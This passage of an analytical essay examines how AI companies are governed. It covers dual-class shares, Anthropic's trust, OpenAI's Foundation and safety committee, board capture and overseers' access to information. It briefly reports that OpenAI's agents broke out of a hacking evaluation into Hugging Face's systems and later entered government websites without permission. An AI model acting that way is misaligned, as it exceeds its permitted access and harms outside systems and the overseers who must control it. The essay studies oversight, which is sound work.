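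Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would reduce their combined stake to about 2%. This would leave them freer to put safety first, but also freer to waste the company's money, because they would bear less of the loss. A halt that reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion would cost the founders about $10 billion with their present holdings and about $2 billion after the donations. If they wasted $1 billion of the company's money on a favourite project after the donations, they would lose about $20 million between them.

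In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled a list of American companies with two or more classes of stock between 1995 and 2002. Insiders (directors and executives) held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic stake in these companies. Because the two percentages differed, the researchers could estimate their effects separately. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders had a larger economic stake, and less when insiders had more votes.

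Founders who expect to run a company badly might be especially keen to keep control, so unequal votes could be a symptom of poor management rather than its cause. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick tried to allow for this by using characteristics that make a dual-class structure more likely but should not directly affect value, such as whether the company bore a person's name when it first sold shares. The estimated effects were similar in size but statistically weaker. The finding is therefore suggestive, and it assumes that a company's name is connected to its value only through its share structure.

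In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie measured the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake. Where the gap was wider, chief executives were paid more, companies more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth, investors placed a lower value on each dollar of cash the company held, and capital spending added less to shareholder value. This pattern is consistent with secure insiders spending other people's money less carefully.

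These results make Class F look risky for investors. The gap at Anthropic is about 40 percentage points, twice the difference between the averages in the earlier sample, and the founders' donations would widen it to about 48. But the studies compared companies where insiders' control was largely unchecked by a separate body. At Anthropic, the trust's four directors can together stop the founders from using the board to approve an acquisition or set their own pay.

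Investors have nevertheless kept buying dual-class shares. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while single-class ones have trailed by 2.4 points.

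Ritter's returns are compatible with the earlier studies. If investors expect founders to waste money, they initially pay less for the shares, and later returns can be good even if the waste occurs. The most promising companies can also insist on unequal votes because investors are eager to buy. Google and Facebook, now Alphabet and Meta, went public with dual-class shares, and their success probably owes more to their businesses than to their voting rules.

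Special shares usually protect founders from other shareholders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Neither company has a separate body that could uphold a halt on a model against Zuckerberg's or Musk's wishes. Anthropic's Class F shares give its founders similar protection. Anthropic also has Class T shares, which protect a body meant to check the founders.

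The research therefore applies more to Class F than to Class T. The insiders in these studies could benefit personally from their control, through higher pay or a larger company to run. Anthropic's trustees do not manage the company and have no shares in it, so they have less opportunity to enrich themselves and less financial reason to pay attention. Studies of pay and acquisitions were not designed to detect a trustee who does too little.

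## Controlling foundations: OpenAI and the Danish model

A controlling foundation is a non-profit organisation that holds enough special shares to choose a company's directors. It usually has a claim on the company's profits as well as votes, whereas Anthropic's trust has only votes. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it, and the remaining directors replace any who leave. Its charter and a public supervisor are the main limits on what its directors do.

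Danish founders have used this form for more than a century. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital but 77% of the votes, because most of its shares carry ten times as many votes as the ones investors can buy. The foundation's articles forbid it to sell these high-vote shares.

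### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

OpenAI adopted a similar structure in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation now controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC) that owns the business. The Foundation received about 26% of the equity, which later investment has diluted. It controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, whose holder appoints every director. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, who thought it unusual for a non-profit with a minority stake to oversee the company.

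The Foundation can also remove directors. The agreements with the two states describe its power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Other shareholders may therefore have some right to remove directors too, but they could not fill the empty seats.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation has a great deal of money at stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by two advocacy groups, values its holding at close to $200 billion. If a halt reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal up to twenty years of grants at that rate. Its directors would not lose this money personally, but they would be able to fund less charitable work.

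The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the new structure in return for a set of commitments. They differ in how easily someone could change them:

| Commitment | Legal source | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | Class N shares | The Foundation consents, after giving California 21 days' notice |
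| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety matters | The company's charter | The company amends its charter |
| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) approves the company's safety decisions | A contract between the Foundation and the company | Both parties agree, and California receives a copy of any material amendment |
| The SSC can require safety measures or halt a release | A resolution of the Foundation's board | The board passes a new resolution, after notifying California |

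The Foundation's board can also choose to give up its Class N shares, according to the California Attorney General, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation does not have that freedom.

The second commitment changes the duties of the company's directors. Most PBC directors must balance profit against other interests. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

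OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety matter, but the agreed definition covers every action and decision SSC members take in that role, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in an earlier review. If the committee halts a model, the halt is therefore a safety matter, and the company's directors may not weigh investors' losses when they respond to it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that its remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health, according to Fortune (2025).

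The duty is hard to enforce because money also serves the mission. A director who wants to lift a halt can argue that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and may sincerely believe it. The charter bars the director from treating investors' losses as a reason in themselves, but a court would struggle to tell the two motives apart.

### Who has to act first

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe to release, the chief executive or a designated alternate decides on each release. A release they approve goes ahead unless the SSC steps in.

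The agreement with California suggests a different default, because it promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. If the company has to wait for approval, managers must first make their case, and a committee that is still unsure can withhold its consent. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has a right of approval or only a right to object.

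Elsewhere, OpenAI has used the more cautious default, which is to pause when uncertain. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an automatic system that watches models during training and testing. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

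### Halting a model and dismissing a chief executive

In 2023, OpenAI's previous board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. A safety halt should usually be easier to sustain than a dismissal, because it requires no successor and staff keep their jobs, colleagues and leader. It can also end when someone fixes the problem, so opponents can wait or work on the safeguards instead of attacking the committee.

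Managers, staff and investors have more reason to fight a long halt than a short one. Suppose a halt costs them w a week and overturning it would cost them c. They gain by fighting a halt of t weeks only if wt is greater than c. If they lose $500 million a week and a fight would cost $5 billion, they would do better to accept any halt shorter than ten weeks. A dismissal imposes most of its cost at once, which is one reason the reaction in 2023 was so fast. But a halt with no end in sight could eventually provoke a similar reaction.

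A dismissal has one advantage over a halt because it removes the person who is resisting. After a halt, the chief executive still runs the tests of whether the model has become safe, chooses who presents the results and can ask the committee every week to reconsider. A halt also works only if managers obey it. If they released the model anyway, the committee would need someone with the power to dismiss them.

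The committee does not have that power itself. It would have to persuade the Foundation's board, which could instruct or replace the company's directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive. In practice, the first two steps involve nearly the same people, since almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

So the committee can stop a release on its own but needs a majority of the larger board to punish anyone who ignores it. That board created the committee's powers by resolution in September 2024. If most of the board opposed a halt, it could try to narrow those powers or change who sits on the committee. It would have to warn California's attorney general before any material change, and OpenAI has promised that the committee will keep its power to halt releases. A change in membership would be harder to challenge, because the promise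 concerns the committee's powers and only its chair is named.

### A veto that depends on a contract

The SSC belongs to the Foundation, so its decisions bind the company only through the Foundation's contract with the company. Until recently, Delaware law cast doubt on contracts of this kind. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed to obtain the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking any of 18 kinds of decision. A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued, and the Court of Chancery ruled on the agreement in February 2024.

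The judge, Travis Laster, held that Moelis's consent rights were invalid because they were in a private contract and covered so much that the board could hardly act without his permission. Many of the same rights would have been lawful if the company had put them in its charter.

Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature changed the law within months. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, in force since August 2024, lets a company promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take specified actions without the approval of named people or bodies. The company must receive something in return, and the contract cannot contain anything that would be unlawful in a charter. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court also reversed the original ruling, because the pension fund had sued too late. (The bank also features in OpenAI's story, since Delaware's attorney general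 hired it as financial adviser on the restructuring.)

OpenAI's contract appears to fit section 122(18), because the Foundation is a shareholder and the law allows the approving body to be one other than the company's board. An investor who sued to cancel the committee's veto would therefore have a weaker case than the pension fund had in 2024. The directors still owe their usual duties when they sign or carry out such a contract, so a court could examine how they used it.

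A veto is still weaker in a contract than in a charter. Changing OpenAI's charter requires a shareholder vote, but the Foundation and the company can change the contract by agreement, and nearly the same directors govern both. The right to enforce the contract also belongs to the Foundation, so its board would have to decide whether to sue if the company ignored a halt. It would have to sue quickly, because a court can order a company not to release a model but can do little about one that customers are already using. Damages would be of little use because the Foundation partly owns the company that would pay them.

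The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can defeat a contractual veto. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. They kept their seats, but Fried and Reiter report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that Unilever overrode them in 2022 by giving the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls.

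OpenAI's terms partly close that route. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to merge, to sell its material assets, or to issue any new shares with votes on directors, apart from a class it has already created. But the Foundation's full board gives these approvals, not the committee that ordered the halt. A licence that let another company run a halted model might also not count as a sale of material assets.

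### What the committee has done with its power

Kolter gave the clearest account of the committee's work when he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said managers had not pushed back.

So the committee does use its power. When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is some evidence against his view. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If managers accept a delay without complaint, they may have chosen it anyway, so it is little evidence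 of what would happen if they objected.

A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an evaluation of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these earlier failures.

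The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack. The most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI (2026). The committee's remit also covers how the company develops models, so the committee could have demanded safer test conditions, but only if it had known about the problem while the tests were running. After the attack, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation and briefed it regularly on new controls.

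OpenAI then paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

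Later that month the company paused training of its most advanced models again, after finding that agents had entered government websites without permission. It also held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI's announcements of the August pause and of its September decision on Astra do not mention the SSC, and neither does Beaumont's report on the later delay. The committee may have asked for the pauses in private. Managers may also have acted early because they expected it to demand a pause, in which case its power had an effect without being used. Or they may have decided largely without considering the committee. The public evidence is consistent with all three explanations. It does show that OpenAI's managers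 will sometimes stop for safety reasons themselves, and when they do, an oversight body does not have to defend a safety decision against them.

The committee also lacked a written standard for one of these decisions. Not For Private Gain notes that the Preparedness Framework did not specify what safeguards a model at the Critical level needed, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. The company designed Astra's safeguards as it went along. If the committee had wanted to object, it could not have pointed to a rule that managers had broken and would have had to defend its own judgement against theirs.

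### How well companies do without owners

Danish evidence suggests that foundation ownership works better than economists long expected. They thought it would work badly because nobody in charge gets rich if the company does well, and no bidder can take over if it does badly.

Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour that combined finance, investment and employment. In an earlier study, Børsting and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies had better reputations, paid their staff more and kept them longer.

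Founders rarely give a failing business to a foundation, so many of these companies were probably strong to begin with. They may also survive longer partly because a foundation can refuse to sell, while other companies disappear when a competitor buys them. This weakens the case that foundations run companies well, but it does suggest that they can keep a company independent for decades, which is closer to what an oversight body needs.

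The lower turnover of managers is harder to interpret. It could mean that foundations are patient, or that they put up with poor managers because no investor forces them to act. A safety body needs to tolerate a costly halt but act quickly if the chief executive evades it.

Loyal, well-paid staff could help a foundation because they have more to lose if they leave. They could also hurt it, because Pagano and Volpin's model suggests that employees with high wages will side with the managers who pay them.

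These studies measure stability and financial results. None of them tests whether foundations make companies safer.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen then asked why some foundations do better than others. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), they used data from 2003 to 2008 on 113 Danish companies. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate a foundation's board is from the company's management, using several indicators, including whether the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. Companies with more managerial distance tended to perform better financially.

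Their explanation is that a separate foundation board behaves like an owner. Its members did not choose the company's strategy, so they can judge from the results whether the managers should stay. Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board helped make the decisions they are supposed to judge.

Hansmann and Thomsen found an association, and the causation could run the other way. A foundation may put its own directors on the company's board because the company is in trouble, so poor performance may cause the closeness. Well-run companies may also find it easier to recruit separate boards. The study measured profit, which even a distant board can read in the accounts. A safety body has to understand test results that managers produce and interpret, so distance may deprive it of more information.

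### Two boards with nearly the same members

OpenAI's Foundation has very little managerial distance from the company. Fried and Reiter observe that it used its appointment power to put all of its own directors except Kolter on the company's board. The company appointed two more directors in July 2026, and they also joined both boards. Bret Taylor chairs both.

Under Denmark's official recommendations for foundations, most of a foundation's directors should not sit on the board of a company it controls, unless that company is a wholly owned holding company. The recommendations are voluntary, but a foundation that departs from them must explain why. To comply, OpenAI's foundation would need several more directors who are not on the company's board.

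The attorneys general asked for less. Delaware gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the chair of the SSC, who do not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the SSC. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) who had worked at OpenAI and in the US government. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

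Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition. California's agreement is worded slightly differently and requires "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, "current" might mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. But an attorney general would have little reason to insist on that reading, since the appointment seems to serve the condition's purpose.

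The committee had four members in late 2025, and all except Kolter sat on both boards. If nobody has left, it now has five, three of whom also sit on the company's board. Those three could outvote Kolter and Christiano. They must consider only safety when they sit on the committee, but the company's board also plans budgets, product launches and perhaps a stock market listing. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

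Under the agreement with California, directors who serve on both boards receive annual training meant to manage this conflict. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer give the training together. A reminder of their duties may help directors who have not noticed a conflict, but it is unlikely to change the views of those who think OpenAI's commercial success and its mission are the same thing.

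Overlap lets directors on both boards hear what the company is planning. The agreements give Kolter much of this information without a seat. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information shared with them. This seems better than overlap, since an observer can learn about a launch without having voted for it, but he still learns only what managers tell the board.

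### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces a board

A foundation can act quickly when its leaders disagree with the company's board. In the autumn of 2025, Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its shares had lost more than half their value since the middle of 2024. The company had already replaced its chief executive that summer. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation and had once run the company, thought Novo Nordisk's board had responded too slowly to changes in the American market.

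The company's board offered to add some new members while keeping most of the existing ones, but the Foundation wanted a much larger change, and they could not agree. On 21 October, seven of the eight shareholder-elected directors, including the chairman, Helge Lund, announced that they would leave. Sørensen became chairman at a special meeting 24 days later, on 14 November. The outgoing directors had no realistic way to resist, because the Foundation had 77% of the votes.

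This is strong evidence that a foundation can use its formal power in practice. But the Foundation's task was easier than anything an AI safety body is likely to attempt. The Foundation wanted the company to make more money, so any disagreement with the other shareholders was only about methods. Sørensen was a credible replacement who knew the business. No rival employer was offering to hire all the staff, and the new chief executive stayed in his job.

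The Novo Nordisk Foundation also had some independence from the board it was judging, since most of the directors it replaced had no ties to it. It gave up part of that independence when it put its own chairman, Sørensen, in charge of the company's board. If the new strategy failed, he would have to judge his own work. OpenAI's Foundation already has this problem because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. They would have to vote to remove themselves to replace that board as thoroughly as Novo Nordisk's foundation did.

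## Capture by management: who picks the members and what they are told

The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board within weeks because its leaders disagreed with that board and knew the business well enough to act. Managers who cannot remove an oversight body can still make such a disagreement less likely by influencing who joins the body and what its members hear. A body captured this way serves, in practice, the people it should be checking. Capture can take years and need not break any rule, and the members may believe they are still independent.

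### How a successful chief executive gets a friendlier board

Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach set out the standard account in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). In their model, a board estimates its chief executive's ability from the company's profits. It can then investigate further and dismiss him if the news is bad. Investigating takes effort, so it is worthwhile only if it might change the board's mind.

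Suppose a new chief executive would be worth 100 to the company. A closer look at the current one will show that they are worth either 20 more or 20 less than the board thought, with equal probability. If the board's estimate is also 100, looking raises the average outcome from 100 to 110, because the board either keeps someone worth 120 or replaces someone worth 80 with someone worth 100. If good profits have raised the estimate to 110, looking adds only 5. At an estimate of 120, it adds nothing, because even bad news would leave the current chief executive as good as a replacement.

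A good record also makes the chief executive hard to replace, which gives him bargaining power. He can use some of it to get new directors who will monitor him less closely, and the board gives up little by agreeing. In the model, boards therefore become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays. A 2007 study by Audra Boone and colleagues followed about a thousand American companies for up to ten years after their stock market listings and found a compatible pattern, with less independent boards where the chief executive had more influence.

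Nobody in the model behaves badly, and shareholders lose little, because the profits that reassure the board are also what shareholders want. A safety body is worse off, because fast-growing revenue makes a chief executive harder to replace without showing that his account of an AI model's dangers is accurate. Checking on safety is as valuable as before, but he has more power to discourage it.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

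*Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, measures this process using co-option, the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. On a board of seven, a new chief executive holds one seat and starts with a co-option of zero. If three of the other six directors retire and are replaced over the next four years, co-option rises to 3/7, or 43%. Two more replacements raise it to 5/7, or 71%. Ordinary turnover can produce this increase without anyone forcing a director out.

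A second version of the measure weights directors by their years of service, since newcomers may have less influence. Suppose the three newcomers have served one, two and three years, the chief executive four, and the three remaining directors ten each. The newcomers account for 6 of the board's 40 years of service, so weighted co-option is only 15%.

In American data from 1996 to 2010, boards with more co-option, meaning a larger share of directors who joined after the chief executive, were less likely to dismiss him after poor results. They also paid him more, without tying his pay more closely to performance. Independent directors who joined after him did not seem to monitor him as closely as those who joined before. A chief executive who stays long enough for many directors to join has probably done well, which might also explain a board's patience. The researchers controlled for his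 length of service, but they cannot fully separate loyalty from deserved trust using an association of this kind.

Co-option is only a proxy for influence over appointments. At a company still run by its founder, nearly every director joined with the founder or later, so the measure is close to its maximum from the start. At Anthropic, Reed Hastings would count as co-opted, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elected him.

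In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (1999), Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack studied how large American companies chose directors. Companies appointed fewer independent directors if the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, or if there was no such committee. They also appointed more outsiders with conflicts of interest, such as people who did business with the company. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share prices reacted less favourably than other companies' did. Investors apparently doubted that a director the chief executive had helped choose would be fully independent.

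Friendship between directors and the chief executive can have a similar effect even when the chief executive has no role in selecting them. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim checked whether directors of large American companies shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or other such ties with the chief executive. Under the usual test, which considers only financial and family ties, 87% of boards were independent. Counting social ties as well reduced that to 62%. The boards that passed both tests paid chief executives less and dismissed them more readily for poor results.

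### Who chose Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's executives picked the trust's first five members, according to a press report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. They chose people with expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

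The existing trustees now choose new ones, but they do so "in consultation with Anthropic". Anthropic (2026) used that phrase when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January. Consultation could mean anything from merely informing the company to giving it something close to a veto. Anthropic (2026) repeated the rule in July when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, and added that trustees are paid only for their time and service.

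Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced him during his seven months as a trustee. But a trustee who might one day want to work for Anthropic has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even without owning shares. His departure left the trust with three members and two empty seats until Stubbs arrived in October.

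Only the chair, Neil Shah, remains from the original five trustees. Paul Christiano, another of the five, left in 2024 and is now on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The prospectus still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the four current trustees made a career in it. Two of them joined in the second half of 2026, so they still depend heavily on others to explain how the company works.

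The founders also have a role in choosing directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using its exemption from Nasdaq's nomination rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, so this is close to the situation Shivdasani and Yermack studied.

The same committee can reportedly send the trust's choice of designated director to an employee vote. One member cannot force a vote over her colleagues' objections, but she will hear about candidates early and can argue against them in private.

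### Why managers tell a strict monitor less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explain in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) why management may tell even a well-chosen board too little. Boards advise chief executives as well as monitor them. A chief executive who shares what he knows gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for the board to overrule him. A more independent board is more likely to overrule him, which gives him more reason to withhold information.

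In a simplified version, good advice is worth a to the chief executive and being overruled costs him b. If an informed board would overrule him with probability m, he shares his information only when

a > mb

Suppose a is 2 and b is 10. If the board would overrule him one time in ten, his expected loss from confiding in it is 1, which is less than a, so he will confide. If it would overrule him one time in three, the expected loss is about 3.3, so he will keep quiet. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendlier board, which intervenes less often but knows more when it does.

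A safety body has less to offer in return. Managers may value its advice on dealing with governments, but they have their own experts on whether a model is dangerous, so a is small. Their loss from a halt, b, is enormous. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, managers then do best to volunteer little, so a rule has to give the body its right to information. The model leaves out managers' own fear of a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to want a second opinion, and the risk that they will be dismissed or sued if they hide a danger and it comes out.

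Adams and Ferreira also consider boards split in two, as in Germany, where a supervisory board monitors and a separate board manages. Greater independence does less harm there, because a chief executive can take advice from one group without giving the other information to use against them. Anthropic's trust combines advising and monitoring, since its trustees advise the company's leaders and also elect the directors who could dismiss those leaders.

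### What Anthropic's August report left out

A dispute about how much AI is speeding up AI research shows how heavily an overseer's judgment can depend on which version of the evidence it sees. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when the acceleration plausibly comes from AI doing the research.

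The company publishes risk reports on such dangers, and the non-profit evaluator METR has reviewed several of them. The February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

The next edition came out in August and covered events up to 15 July. In the public version, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From numbers in the same document, METR calculated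 that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

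An overseer's picture would have depended on what it could read:

| Evidence available | What an overseer would have learned |
|---|---|
| Public version of the August report | The speed-up was below the threshold of two |
| Private version | It was probably just below two, but might be above |
| Private version and an analyst | One indicator gave 1.97 |
| METR's access from August to October | By October the rate had roughly doubled, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising |

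An overseer who saw only the public version would have had no reason to ask questions. Anyone with the information in the second row could have calculated the third, given enough time and skill. Part-time trustees might still have missed the result, even with the full private report.

The omission was small and did not conceal a catastrophe. But small differences matter near a threshold, and managers drafted the sentence that placed the company below it. The correction appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the end of the period the report covered. Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company announced in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

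The trust could have had the August report checked sooner. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

### What outside evaluators can and cannot tell a board

METR's longer study gives some idea of how much work independent evidence takes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment.

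The public could not check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, the co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. That may well be a sound reason not to publish the evidence, but an oversight body that keeps secrets could read the full version.

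Earlier reviews gave Anthropic more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it made no redactions. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, its main evidence was 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also had ten working days to test the model, and Anthropic could then edit the summary.

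The November terms were better. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Some of the evidence concerned models that Anthropic's staff were already using but the public had never seen. An oversight body that asks for information only when a release is near would miss these models.

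### Advisory boards that companies could ignore

An advisory ethics board depends on managers for its members, its information and any effect it has. Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics in March 2019. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council little more than a week after announcing it, before its first meeting. Closing it was easier for the company than defending or replacing her.

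Axon's board lasted longer and had real discussions with the company. In spring 2022 a majority of its members voted against even a limited police trial of Taser-carrying drones. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced the plan for drones in schools that led nine members to resign. He paused the project amid public criticism before they left.

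The public learned from the resignations that Axon had ignored its own advisers, and the outcry probably contributed to the pause. But members can resign only once, and the company no longer has to hear their objections after they leave. A threat to resign also has little effect on managers who would be glad to see the members go.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, has more protection. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, so managers cannot cut off its funding by refusing next year's budget. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's policy recommendations. By its own count, Meta has acted on, or is acting on, about three-quarters of those recommendations.

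In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April, Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company for acting "hastily" and publishing no assessment of the effect on human rights. The board could not reverse the change, because its rulings bind Meta only in individual cases, not on policy. In January 2026 it took its first case about a permanent account ban. Secure funding and binding rulings have kept the board running and useful, but Meta still decides the questions that matter most to its business.

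### Keeping managers out of appointments

When trustees choose their own successors, as they already do at Anthropic's trust, management loses formal control over appointments. The evidence that this keeps a board independent is mostly indirect. Danish foundations, many of which use this rule, have stayed independent for decades, but nobody has shown that the rule is the reason. Trustees also tend to pick people they know, so if the founders chose the first trustees, the next group may include many of the founders' friends.

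There is better evidence for limiting executives' part in selection. Shivdasani and Yermack's results suggest that Anthropic should take Daniela Amodei off the nominating committee and replace "in consultation with Anthropic" with a defined right, perhaps to comment on candidates in writing. But formal exclusion has limits, since executives can still suggest candidates to committee members. American exchanges tightened their rules on nominating committees in 2003, and Coles and his colleagues still found effects of co-option in data running to 2010.

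A waiting period would deal with the problem raised by Cuéllar's move. If former trustees could not work for the company for, say, two years after leaving, the hope of a job there would have less influence on their decisions about a halt. But the trust might find it harder to recruit, since people who understand AI companies often want to work in them.

### Evidence that does not pass through managers

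In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overseer's real authority depends on finding things out for itself. Having its own staff and budget makes this easier. A permanent team of three could do a study on the scale of METR's about every two months, if the company gave it access. Trustees could also ask the team whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary.

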